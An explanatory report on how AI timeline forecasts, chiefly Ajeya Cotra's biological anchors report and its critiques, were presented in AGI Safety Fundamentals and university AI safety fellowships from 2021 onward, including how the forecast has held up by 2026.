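# AI timelines in university AI safety groups and introductory courses

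## Student groups, introductory courses and AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as doing every human job. Since 2021, thousands of students and career changers have first met such forecasts on a reading list for a university discussion group or an online course such as AGI Safety Fundamentals. A group in Cambridge, England, started that course in 2021, and the non-profit BlueDot Impact later took it over. These groups and courses teach AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and many also try to bring people into the field. Timelines matter for both purposes because a student has little reason to study the dangers of powerful AI now if it is a century away, but may wonder whether to finish a degree if it is five years away.

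Most of the forecasts on these lists are about either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI. AGI is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, though nearly every source defines it differently. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

### What a forecast has to state

A forecast date means little unless the forecaster says what is supposed to happen by then. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers conducted in the autumn of 2023. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their forecast reached 50%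 in 2116. The 69-year gap surprised Grace and colleagues, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and they suspect that much of the gap comes from the wording. The form of the question also affected the answers. Respondents who named the year by which they would give the "every task" milestone a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it, in effect, 34 years away. A student group organiser could accurately cite this survey for either 2047 or 2116, depending on the milestone.

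In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) chooses his milestone for planning, because he wants to know by when a plan needs to have worked. He forecasts when AI could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, or will have made half of all people permanently unemployable, or will have doubled the global rate of technological progress. One reader objected that these events could happen years apart and that people would argue over whether each had happened. Ord conceded that the milestone is vague, but replied that a precise one, such as AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, makes the forecaster estimate how hard the last 1% will be, which has little to do with the deadline people care about.

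The second thing to ask for is probabilities. People usually quote a median forecast, the year by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived, but this doesn't show how likely the forecaster thinks earlier or later dates are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a fuller forecast. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by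 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, if one treats these figures as a single person's forecast.

Two forecasts with the same median can have quite different implications for the next few years. Suppose two people both give a median of 2038. The first is fairly sure and puts the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2031 at 2%. The second is very unsure and puts it at 20%, with a good deal of probability on the second half of the century. A student about to start a five-year doctorate can almost ignore the early scenario on the first forecast, but on the second there is a one in five chance that the milestone arrives before they finish.

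The second forecaster's view is close to Ord's own. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, and he puts the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he kept the same median and still could not rule out arrival within nine months. He also thinks a single year is a bad way to communicate timelines to the public, because most people take it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened.

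### Groups and the courses they copy

Many of the first AI safety student groups grew out of, or had support from, effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. EA already had a standard way to introduce students to its ideas, the introductory fellowship, which is usually unpaid despite its name. The EA Forum's *Introductory fellowship* describes a programme of weekly readings and discussions for 3 to 10 people, lasting 6 to 10 weeks, and places it in a group's "funnel", the steps by which a newcomer becomes a committed member. UChicago EA's *Introductory Fellowship* is typical. It runs for six weeks, with an hour or two of material and an hour's discussion each week. Three to five fellows meet with a facilitator, who leads the discussion, and fellows are eligible for a regional "Next Steps" retreat. *New intro fellowship program curriculum for groups*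 has one to two hours of core readings a week, plus an exercise and optional further readings.

*Cause-specific fellowships*, a guide for organisers, describes a programme that keeps the small groups, the facilitator and the fixed curriculum, but covers only one candidate for the world's most pressing problem and considers what would be useful in a career. AGI Safety Fundamentals adopted this format, and student groups devoted to AI safety alone now run their own versions. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students willing to found new groups, counted groups at 37 of the top 100 US universities in 2026. The groups' money and mentoring come largely from Kairos, a non-profit. It took over the funding of their organisers from the foundation Open Philanthropy in July 2025, and has gone from supporting 15 organisers a semester to more than 100 (Kairos, 2026).

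Few of these groups write a curriculum from scratch. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2023), which supports EA groups, pointed organisers to the AGI Safety Fundamentals reading lists and to a version for groups that prefer to read during the meeting. A student group's *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship* (2025) drew most of its material from BlueDot's course, and *AI, AGI, AI Safety*, another group's plan for a first meeting, has an eight-week programme "roughly based on" the same source. *I made an AI safety fellowship what I wish I knew* describes how an organiser in Christchurch, New Zealand, built a course from BlueDot's materials for around nine people a week. It still took about 150 hours. Groups also share wording. BAIST's *Technical Program Syllabus Fall 2024* (2024), from Brown University, and the syllabus of AI Safety UCI, at the University of California, Irvine, have almost identical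 welcome notes, and both describe the programme as a "first step in exploring a career in technical AI safety research".

So a few people choosing readings for one online course can determine what students hear about AI timelines, even on campuses those people have never visited. But a group that adopts the course may cut the forecasting week or swap its texts, so a course described as "based on BlueDot" may not include a particular reading.

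### One week in a fellowship

BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024) is a guide for facilitators of its March 2024 course on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. It describes a week of the course almost minute by minute. In the second week, participants first spend two to three hours at home on the readings and written exercises, one of which is to research a case of an AI system going wrong. The facilitator copies the activities into a document that the whole cohort can edit, and everyone meets on a video call for an hour and fifty minutes.

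Participants spend the first 15 minutes of the call on whatever the readings left unclear, writing down their questions and reading each other's before talking. They then take five minutes to vote by gut response on six statements. The first is that transformative AI "will be developed in the next 15 years", and another is that good AIs will protect people from bad ones. Participants spend ten minutes in pairs finding out where their votes differ and which beliefs explain the differences, then continue for 15 minutes as a full group before each person writes down a takeaway. After a break, they teach one another the cases they researched. They spend the last 15 minutes reflecting, including on any actions they plan to take as a result of the session.

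This exercise has some merit as a way to discuss timelines, since the pairs have to look for the source of a disagreement. But a vote records only which way a participant leans. Someone who puts the chance at 45% and someone who puts it at 5% may both disagree with the statement, even though their estimates have very different implications for planning.

Campus versions often require less work. BAIST students did about an hour of reading and an hour of discussion in a single weekly meeting, and had no work outside it. The Irvine version included dinner.

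Toward the end of BlueDot's course, in the seventh week, participants spent half an hour working in pairs on each other's career plans. Each wrote down a main plan for the following six months, such as applying for jobs, studying further, or using what they had learned in their current job. They then worked on a project for several weeks.

### Two uses of a timeline reading

An organiser can assign a forecast to show that AI could matter within a participant's lifetime. BlueDot Impact introduced its first week this way, describing transformative AI as something that could arrive "in your lifetime". This is a modest claim, since a 20-year-old in 2026 can expect to live into the 2080s and nearly every forecast above puts a large share of its probability before then. The 2116 median is the exception, but the surveyed researchers still gave a 10% chance by 2037. A 10% chance of such a large event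 within about a decade is reason enough to spend eight weeks reading about it.

The same forecast can also be used to argue that a participant must act soon, but this requires a much nearer date, one close enough that finishing a degree or doctorate would use up a large part of the time left. A median of 2050 comfortably supports the first conclusion but gives little support for acting soon, unless the forecast puts a lot of probability on the early years.

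Even a near date for transformative AI does not determine what a particular student should do. Ord gives the example of writing a book, which he estimates takes about five years to have an effect. His forecast gives a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, so the project keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, as completing a PhD might, it would still be the best option about half the time after accounting for timelines. He acknowledges, however, that direct work on AI safety is more valuable now because fewer people are doing it than will be later.

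A reply beneath the essay takes that point much further. The commenter gives a 25% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five, and thinks most people should concentrate on those scenarios. The commenter argues that they are riskier and easier to plan for, because less will have changed, and that work aimed at them stays useful if AI takes longer. Someone could accept Ord's dates and still be persuaded, since little of this depends on the median. For undergraduates, though, the argument requires that a beginner can become useful within a couple of years. Kairos once estimated that this takes the strongest people in its programmes one to three years. It now says five to nine months, mainly because of "a much stronger perception of urgency", with some leaving university to work on AI safety directly. That estimate should not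 reassure the median participant, because it covers only a selected minority (for the student group programme, perhaps the top 30%).

An older argument for urgency works even with later dates. Ord, drawing on an essay by the policy researcher Helen Toner, recounts that before ChatGPT "short timelines" meant something like 10 to 20 years, and people argued for starting at once because preparation could take that long. This is a decent argument for having a research field, but it doesn't show that a particular second-year student should change course this term. Using it to justify such a change is close to what critics inside effective altruism later complained of when they accused university groups of pressing students into AI safety.

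### What the surviving syllabi can show

A reading list shows what organisers assigned, but it is weaker evidence of what participants read, and weaker still of what they came to believe. In *Thread*, on the EA Forum, Clifford asked people who had taken AGI Safety Fundamentals for their reflections. One, who typically prepared for two or three hours a week, said they often skipped the short introductions to each week and did not always read carefully. Another wanted more counter-arguments to the classic case for AI risk. A third had hoped for arguments on both sides of whether AI threatens human survival, found few, and finished with much the same opinion as before. People who volunteer their reflections on such a forum are probably keener than the average participant, who is likely to have read less of the assigned material than these answers suggest.

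The list also doesn't show how a facilitator used a reading. Facilitators' plans, participants' notes and forum posts help, but much of what happened in the sessions isn't public, and many resource pages require a login. For example, BlueDot's blank voting table is public, but each cohort recorded its votes in its own document.

Stored copies of course pages can also mislead, because each shows the page on only one day. BlueDot Impact told facilitators to copy the activities just before each session because the plans changed so often, and it replaced the whole set within months. In spring 2026, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), a course run by the student group MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), had a unit called "Transformative AI and Current Trajectory". By summer, MAIA had renamed it "Trends & Timelines" without changing its description. A search of old syllabi for the word "timelines" would find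 the second title but miss the first. At Harvard, AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* covers the same topic under the phrase "expert predictions on AI progress".

Nobody appears to have compiled a complete list of these syllabi. Some groups published theirs on a public website, but most of those that worked from a private document left no record. It is therefore possible to confirm that a particular group assigned a certain forecast in a given term, but much harder to establish what most groups did.

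## The first AGI Safety Fundamentals courses and biological anchors, 2021 to early 2023

AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF) grew out of a Cambridge reading group that was not working well. In late 2020 the group, which met to discuss a paper or blog post, was the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge. Some members knew a good deal about machine learning and others almost nothing, and keen newcomers tended to leave because nobody had taught them the background. That November an organiser from EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism group, discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, who offered to write a curriculum. Ngo had been a research engineer at the AI company DeepMind, and by the time of his interview in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022) he was working on AI governance and forecasting at OpenAI.

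The first round ran from January to March 2021. Ten leaders of AI safety groups took the course in two cohorts of five. Ngo led one cohort and the researcher Evan Hubinger led the other. EA Cambridge wanted these ten to facilitate later rounds.

The organiser expected about 50 applications for the second round that summer and got more than 250. EA Cambridge accepted 168 participants and found 28 facilitators. After an introductory talk on machine learning, participants read for about two hours each week for seven weeks and met weekly in groups of about five for an hour and a half. They could then spend four weeks on a project. Around 120 participants came to at least three-quarters of the discussions, and 83 filled in the feedback form.

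EA Cambridge published that feedback only for the programme as a whole, so it is hard to know what participants thought of the first week. Respondents gave the readings an average of 7.5 out of 10, though a few found them too "philosophical" or abstract. Some wanted more on strategy, including on when transformative AI will come. On average, respondents put their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at 68%, up from the 57.5% they remembered giving it before the course. This probably overstates the effect, since only about half the participants answered and they had to recall their earlier estimate. The course left 42% of respondents more concerned about AI risk, 5% less concerned and 49% unchanged. The organisers listed several reasons for the increased concern, such as how few people were working on the problem and how few concrete paths to safety there were, but the list did not include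 the possibility that AGI might come soon.

The organisers also had doubts about their programme. They planned to tell the next cohort that a career in AI safety was unlikely to be the best fit for all of them, and to encourage people to work out for themselves which problem most deserved their effort instead of deferring to a consensus in effective altruism. They wondered whether someone should run a separate programme that weighed the arguments for and against AI safety, since theirs mainly introduced those in favour.

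### Week 1, version by version

Versions of the first week survive from four points in the course's early history. They differ in whether participants had to read a forecast and in whose account of it they read. The forecast was always a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Her "biological anchors" method uses comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, and then estimates when somebody could afford that much. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, summarised the report for lay readers in *Forecasting Transformative AI* on his blog, Cold Takes. The blogger Scott Alexander later wrote a more sceptical account, *Biological Anchors*, on Astral Codex Ten (2022).

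| Version | Forecast in the week 1 core reading | Other reading on timing |
|---|---|---|
| Undated list adapted from Cambridge's | None | A summary of Cotra's report by the researcher Rohin Shah, optional in weeks 3 and 4 |
| Late 2021 | Karnofsky's summary, 30 of about 80 minutes | The timelines section of a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, core in week 2 |
| 2022 | Karnofsky's summary, 30 of about 75 minutes | Carlsmith's section, an expert survey and papers on computing trends, all further reading |
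| Early 2023 | Alexander's essay | An expert survey and papers on computing trends, optional |

The undated list is the *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, whose compilers credit Cambridge's syllabus. It probably follows a version from before late 2021, because its required texts for week 2 include an essay on whether humans will build goal-directed agents. A reader of the late 2021 curriculum remarked that Ngo had just moved that essay from required to optional. Week 1 of the list covers what AGI is and how people might achieve it, but not when. The required texts for that week are about the likely effects of machine intelligence, the nature of superintelligence, and the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods which exploit more computation have beaten methods built on human insight. Because the list is an adaptation, its compilers, rather than Ngo, may have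 chosen to leave out a forecast.

By late 2021 Karnofsky's summary was the longest core reading of week 1. Ngo introduced Cotra's report as the most comprehensive on the topic. He told participants that she thought the necessary computation would "probably be feasible within the next four decades", and that the estimate was highly uncertain. Carlsmith's timelines section seems to have been added to week 2 almost by accident. The same reader had complained that the required texts now assumed AGI would have large-scale goals. Ngo agreed, and swapped in two sections of Carlsmith's report because he thought Carlsmith dealt with that question best. One was on timelines, but Ngo's introduction to the week mentions only the material on goals.

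The 2022 list has Ngo's clearest statement on how to use the forecast. In the *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, he told participants that most of the material doesn't depend on strong claims about when AGI will arrive, so they should try not to spend a disproportionate share of the discussion on the timelines reading. He did think it would be useful for them to consider what evidence would move their expectations in either direction. He didn't ask for a date in any of the week's discussion prompts. In the closest one, he asked how the claim that people will eventually build transformative AGI could turn out to be false, and how likely that is.

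This was sensible advice for most of the course. A participant can learn why an AI might pick up the wrong goal in training without any view on whether that will matter in 2030 or 2070. The advice fit less well with week 7, which included careers in alignment, since someone choosing between a job and a doctorate needs some view on timing.

Ngo also noted that Cotra's forecast was fairly consistent with a 2017 survey of AI researchers, but this is weak support because answers to such surveys vary so much with the wording of the question. More important, the 2022 list included no critique of Cotra's method in that week's core or further reading, though plenty existed. Aldred, who had not yet seen them collected, gathered the summaries, responses and rebuttals in *AI timelines by bio anchors* in July 2022. A participant who did all the assigned reading would have encountered the forecast only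 through a summary by the head of the organisation that employed its author.

That changed in early 2023, when BlueDot Impact was running the course. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* lists Alexander's essay among the main resources and no longer includes Karnofsky's summary. Week 1 also focused more on timing than before. A participant's notes, *Key Concepts in AI Safety Technical Fundamentals*, list evaluating "if/when AGI could be developed" among its learning goals. A reading on the intelligence explosion, the idea that AI progress will speed up sharply once AI does the work of improving AI, had moved from week 3 to week 1.

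The new essay did not necessarily change what people took away. Reynolds took the course in 2021, facilitated it in 2022 and 2023, and wrote it up in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*. He lists Alexander's essay among the week 1 materials, but his discussion of timelines uses Cotra's report, a chart from Karnofsky's blog and Karnofsky's advice to treat the dates as rough bounds. He doesn't mention the main objection to Cotra's method, which Alexander's essay sets out. He used Cotra's estimate of about an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100 to conclude that human intellectual superiority will largely fade before the end of the century.

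BlueDot Impact replaced this curriculum in 2024, but the essay stayed in use a little longer elsewhere. MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, assigned the essay's first two parts in the winter of 2023–24 to people who were supposed to have already taken the BlueDot course. MATS went further than Ngo in its discussion questions, asking scholars which of Cotra's estimates they disagreed with, whether that made their own dates earlier or later, and what they would have to observe to believe that only ten years, five years or six months were left.

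### How the method works

In her 169-page report, Cotra gives a range of estimates for how many arithmetic operations it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. For each later year, she estimates how many operations a developer could afford and how far better methods would have reduced the requirement. Her probability that a developer could afford to train a transformative model by a given year is the share of the reduced estimates that fall within the developer's budget.

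The first estimate starts with the brain's computation, which *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) puts at the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Cotra assumes that a transformative model would need about ten times as much, 10^16 FLOP per second, to run at human speed, because the designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain's. Training the model takes far more computation than running it.

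To work out how much computation it takes to train a model from how much it takes to run it, Cotra needs the number of parameters, the values that a network learns. In typical networks, each parameter accounts for about 1 to 100 operations every time the network processes an input. Based on how fast people talk, read and react, she expects a transformative model to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second, so a model that performs 10^16 operations a second would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She centres her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a human brain.

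More parameters need more training data, and researchers had measured roughly how the one grows with the other. This leads to her formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations per "subjective second", meaning the time the model takes to do about as much thinking as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training samples, with K and α taken from those measurements, and H is the length of each sample in subjective seconds.

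Cotra called H, the "effective horizon length", her biggest source of uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains it as the amount of data it takes to find out whether a small change to the system has made it better or worse. For a model that learns to handle customer service calls, the horizon can't be much longer than a call, which lasts a few minutes. Cotra thought it would be far shorter, because much of the learning consists of producing sensible English, and the model gets feedback on that with nearly every word. But if a transformative model needs abilities like those that natural selection shaped in humans, where the feedback was whether somebody survived and had children, one sample could last for years. Cotra considered horizons from one second to several years plausible, and across that range her median requirement rises from about 10^31 FLOP to about 10^38.

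She split this range into short, medium and long horizons, which make up three of her six anchors. Each of the others answers the question of scale differently:

- The lifetime anchor counts the computation that a brain performs between birth and the age of 32. That is about a billion seconds, so at 10^15 operations a second it comes to 10^24. Cotra adjusted this a long way upward, to a median of about 10^28.
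- The genome anchor keeps the 10^16 operations a second but assumes that the model needs only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, which is far fewer than the brain has synapses.
- The evolution anchor counts the computation in all the nervous systems that have existed since the first neurons. More than 90% of it took place in nematodes, a group of tiny worms.

Cotra put the most weight on the three horizon-based anchors. She gave the six anchors a combined 90% and reserved the other 10% for the possibility that all of them are much too low.

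The second half of the report is about how much computation developers can afford, based on three trends. Computation gets cheaper as hardware improves, developers become willing to spend more on a single training run, and algorithmic progress (better designs and training methods) reduces the number of operations needed for a given result. Cotra combined these trends with her spread of requirements and estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

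Strictly speaking, these are the chances that enough computation will be affordable by each date. Developers would still have to build the AI, and they might find a way to do it with less computation than any of the anchors suggest. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out but still found the method useful for putting rough limits on the date. In his earlier summary, which participants read, he called it the most informative forecast he knew but warned that its many assumptions counted against its reliability.

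In 2022 Cotra moved her median estimate from about 2050 to about 2040. Reynolds told his readers about the new figure, but the introduction to week 1 on the 2022 list still described the old one.

### One anchor, from the brain to a date

The short-horizon anchor shows how the parts of the estimate combine and how much depends on growth rates. Its median training requirement is 10^31 FLOP. The model performs 10^16 operations per subjective second, so this amounts to 10^15 seconds of training, or about 30 million years of experience, roughly a million times what a person has by adulthood.

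OpenAI trained GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, with about 10^23 FLOP. So the largest training run at the time fell short by eight orders of magnitude.

For this anchor, Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the requirement every three years, up to a total improvement of roughly a hundredfold. Bigger training runs have to close the rest of the gap. Alexander later put the overall growth she expected at a factor of 3.6 a year. Algorithms account for a factor of about 1.3, which leaves a factor of about 2.8 for cheaper hardware and higher spending.

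At those rates, algorithmic progress would have cut the requirement to about 3 × 10^29 FLOP after 15 years, and the largest training run would have grown about five million times, to 5 × 10^29 FLOP. The largest run would first meet the requirement shortly before that, around the end of 2034.

The long-horizon figure of 10^38 leaves 15 orders of magnitude to make up. Algorithms can contribute only two of them before reaching Cotra's ceiling, and at a factor of 2.8 a year the other 13 take until about 2049. This calculation is rougher than Cotra's own model, which does not hold growth constant. Uncertainty about whether a training sample lasts seconds or years therefore changes the requirement by a factor of ten million and the date by about 15 years. Faster growth would make both dates earlier and shrink the gap between them.

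These figures gave someone in the 2022 cohort little reason to drop out of university. A 20-year-old would be about 50 at the median date, and the estimated chance of transformative AI within nine years was 10%.

### Yudkowsky's objection

The best-known critic was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had been writing about AI risk for two decades. His reply, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, argued that the method was wrong in principle and its dates too late. He offered few numbers of his own, though Alexander mentions a not entirely serious bet that gave even odds on 2030.

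Yudkowsky argued in part that computation and knowledge don't trade off as smoothly as the model assumes. His example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. If algorithmic progress only halves the computation needed for a task every three years or so, somebody in 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo with the techniques of the time and 8 to 16 times its computing power. But in 2006 researchers were only just working out how to train networks with many layers, and it is hard to believe that that much extra hardware would have made up for everything they didn't know.

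If that is right, knowing how much computation a brain or evolution used is little help in predicting when engineers will succeed, because they will be using methods that nobody has thought of yet. Yudkowsky also concluded that if existing methods weren't going to work until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then. He therefore expected AI to come early, either because existing methods worked sooner than Cotra thought or because something replaced them.

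Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the report explicitly does not make about how people will develop transformative AI and how its estimates of computation relate to an overall forecast. This is fair, since Cotra didn't claim that engineers would copy the brain, and someone who uses her estimate as one input among several can allow for a breakthrough. But it answers the criticism less well for a student who had read a 30-minute summary and no other forecast.

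Other critics accepted the general approach but questioned the inputs. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* pointed out that Cotra had, by her own account, spent most of her time on the 2020 requirement and relatively little on hardware prices, algorithms and spending. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model amounted to assuming that computation would keep getting cheaper. He added in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image classifiers.

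A commenter on *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* questioned averaging the anchors, noting that if a transformative model had to satisfy every condition, one should take the latest date instead. The evolution anchor may also be too low to serve as a safe upper limit, because it counts only the computation in animals' neurons. Rerunning evolution would also require simulating their environment, and nobody knows how much computation that would add.

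Yudkowsky had called estimating AI timelines from biology a trick that never works. Alexander was less certain, and subtitled his 2022 essay "A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work".

### How the forecast looks in 2026

Four years later, Alexander revisited biological anchors in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). He concludes that Cotra got most of the difficult things right but badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which was supposed to be easy to estimate. She correctly predicted that AI would improve mainly through more computation, at a steady and measurable rate, and her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the research organisation Epoch AI has since put the figure for leading models at around 200%. Overall, she expected the effective computation behind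 the best models to grow 3.6 times a year, and it grew 10.7 times.

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component. According to her main source, matching AlexNet, an early image classifier, took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, which is a halving about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years. She argued that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet, and that such a model might need progress on several separate problems.

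The AlexNet figure and the adjustment to it both made the forecast too slow. A threefold gain each year halves the compute needed about every seven and a half months, so even the unadjusted figure would have been too slow by a factor of two. Alexander explains that later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and by 2019 matching AlexNet was easy. At the rate Epoch AI measured, algorithms would have improved a hundredfold by the end of 2024, which is all the improvement Cotra allowed for the short-horizon anchor.

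With the faster growth and without that ceiling, the short-horizon date in the worked example moves from about 2034 to about 2028, and the long-horizon date from 2049 to about 2035. John Crox did this calculation more rigorously in 2025. He used researcher Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model, which added the effect of AI speeding up AI research and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox replaced the original inputs with Epoch AI's figures, he got 2030.

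Alexander's treatment of the horizon anchors is less convincing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a system's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that it completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. When Alexander wrote, this was approaching a day, and he took it to rule out the version of Cotra's model in which a transformative AI needs a horizon of only seconds. But METR measures what a trained system can do, whereas Cotra's horizon is about how much experience it takes to tell whether a change in training has helped. A model could learn from very short samples and still carry out a long task. This objection makes little difference to Alexander's result, since he finds that it hardly changes when he keeps only the anchor he considers most plausible, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days.

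Alexander divides the credit between Cotra and Yudkowsky. In Cotra's favour, no new paradigm has made the calculation obsolete, but he thinks Yudkowsky's argument that AI would come before the 2050s one way or another was "basically on the mark". He also quotes Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research, who had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single numbers for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Using a range for each would have given early dates more probability and shown how much the result depended on algorithmic progress. Instead, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median Alexander now considers normal.

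*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply from later in 2026, gives Cotra much less credit. It accepts that multiplying rough guesses often gives a decent answer, since the errors partly cancel. Five guesses that are each off by a factor of two will typically give a product that is off by a factor of four or five. (The essay's own estimate of the number of car dealerships in the United States is off by a factor of ten.) But this only works if every guess has some connection to the truth. If one of them could be off by any amount, so could the answer, and averaging several such answers doesn't help. The essay argues that the nematode figure should have been the warning sign, because the amount of computation in ancient worms has no obvious bearing on how hard it is to build an AI. In its view, people should have doubted the other figures too, because the process behind them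 had produced this one and kept it.

The essay also argues that the way AI improves has changed in an important respect. Since 2024, developers have made large gains by letting models work longer on each answer. The essay estimates that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation took about a hundred times as much as the one before. It concludes that much of the recent progress must have come from sources Cotra's model didn't include. A commenter replied that letting models work longer soon costs more than hiring a person to do the work, and that the gain is small compared with the many orders of magnitude that came from bigger training runs. Alexander takes much the same view.

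The evidence on the inputs favours Alexander's account, because correcting one badly researched number, with smaller corrections to the rest, moves the answer by more than a decade. That is a different problem from using a method with no connection to reality. But the corrected answer's agreement with present forecasts is less impressive than it looks, because the answer is so sensitive to the inputs and Crox chose his corrections when everyone already knew how fast AI had improved. Yudkowsky gave readers no calculation to correct, but anyone who adopted his rough dates in 2022 would have been closer to what most people in the field now expect.

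It is too early to know whether Cotra's date was right, or to state as fact that it was twenty years off. Alexander describes current opinion as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s and treats a median in the 2050s as no longer plausible. But in 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still gave 2050 for its definition of AGI, assuming AGI arrives this century. That is only two years before Cotra's original median, though her milestone differs from the panel's and experts can be slow to adjust.

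If the nearer dates are right, the early AGISF reading lists made the situation look less urgent than it was. A participant in 2022 read that transformative AI would probably be affordable within four decades, while the corrected model would have predicted eight years.

One commenter on the 2026 reply thought Cotra should have kept the number private. He once had to estimate the size of the market for carbon fibre in cars ten years ahead, found that reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart, and persuaded his bosses to publish a flowchart of possible developments instead. Cotra had a similar worry when she released the draft in September 2020 (*Draft report on AI timelines*). She asked people not to share it widely in a "low-bandwidth way", such as posting its main graphs on social media, but about a year later a summary of it was core reading.

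## How student groups used the course and argued for urgency, 2021 to 2023

EA Cambridge published the AGISF reading list and a guide for facilitators, so student groups could run the course on their campuses. At least nine groups did so in spring 2022, including those at Oxford, Stanford, MIT and Georgia Tech. Some participants then planned to lead the next round. A University of Virginia student who took the 2022 course wrote *AI writeup part 1* to clarify their thinking, and hoped to use it as a reference when they started facilitating.

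Groups also changed the course to suit their students, and some of those changes affected how much time students spent on Cotra's forecast.

### The forecast in campus versions of the course

The fastest version of the course took three days over a weekend in June 2022, when up to six people, some from Harvard's EA group, covered seven weeks of readings. They planned to skim each text in a fifth of the suggested time and then discuss it for about twice as long as they had read. That schedule allowed six minutes to read the 30-minute summary of the biological anchors report and 13 to discuss it. The five who stayed to the end said they had got what they wanted, though the organisers worried about how much participants would remember.

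That autumn the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST, later renamed AISST) and MAIA, the MIT group, had participants do the reading during their two-hour meetings. They read a text in silence, discussed it, and went on to the next. HAIST had assigned the readings as homework in the spring, and its organisers thought people understood them better in the new format, perhaps because they no longer rushed through them beforehand. Sam Marks adapted the curriculum with help from Ngo, dropping the projects and some whole topics, including governance and inverse reinforcement learning (working out what someone wants from how they behave). It is unclear from the announcement of the new version whether he kept a forecast. Marks preferred texts of 20 minutes or less, so the biological anchors summary would have been hard to include.

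AGISF put this version on its own website for other groups to use. According to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, more than 230 people applied to the two groups' fellowship, about 130 enrolled, and about 60 were still attending near the end of the term. HAIST described its admissions as selective.

Participants' average interest in an AI safety career rose from 4.7 before the programme to 7.4 after it, apparently out of 10. The organisers acknowledged that some of the rise occurred because about 40% of participants had dropped out and didn't answer the second time. Dropout could account for most of it. If those who left had started with an average interest of 2, those who stayed would have started at 6.5, and the programme would have raised their interest by less than a point.

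Columbia's EA group (CUEA) gave the forecast more prominence. In the summer of 2022 it ran two remote groups modelled on the Cambridge course. According to *Facilitator help wanted for Columbia EA AI safety groups* (2022), CUEA had over 50 applicants and offered to pay facilitators because it didn't have enough. One of the two groups spent four weeks on readings and four on projects, and called its first week "A Short What, Why, and When of AGI". CUEA made Karnofsky's summary of biological anchors required reading. The summary took up 30 of the 105 minutes of required reading for students who already knew the basics of AI.

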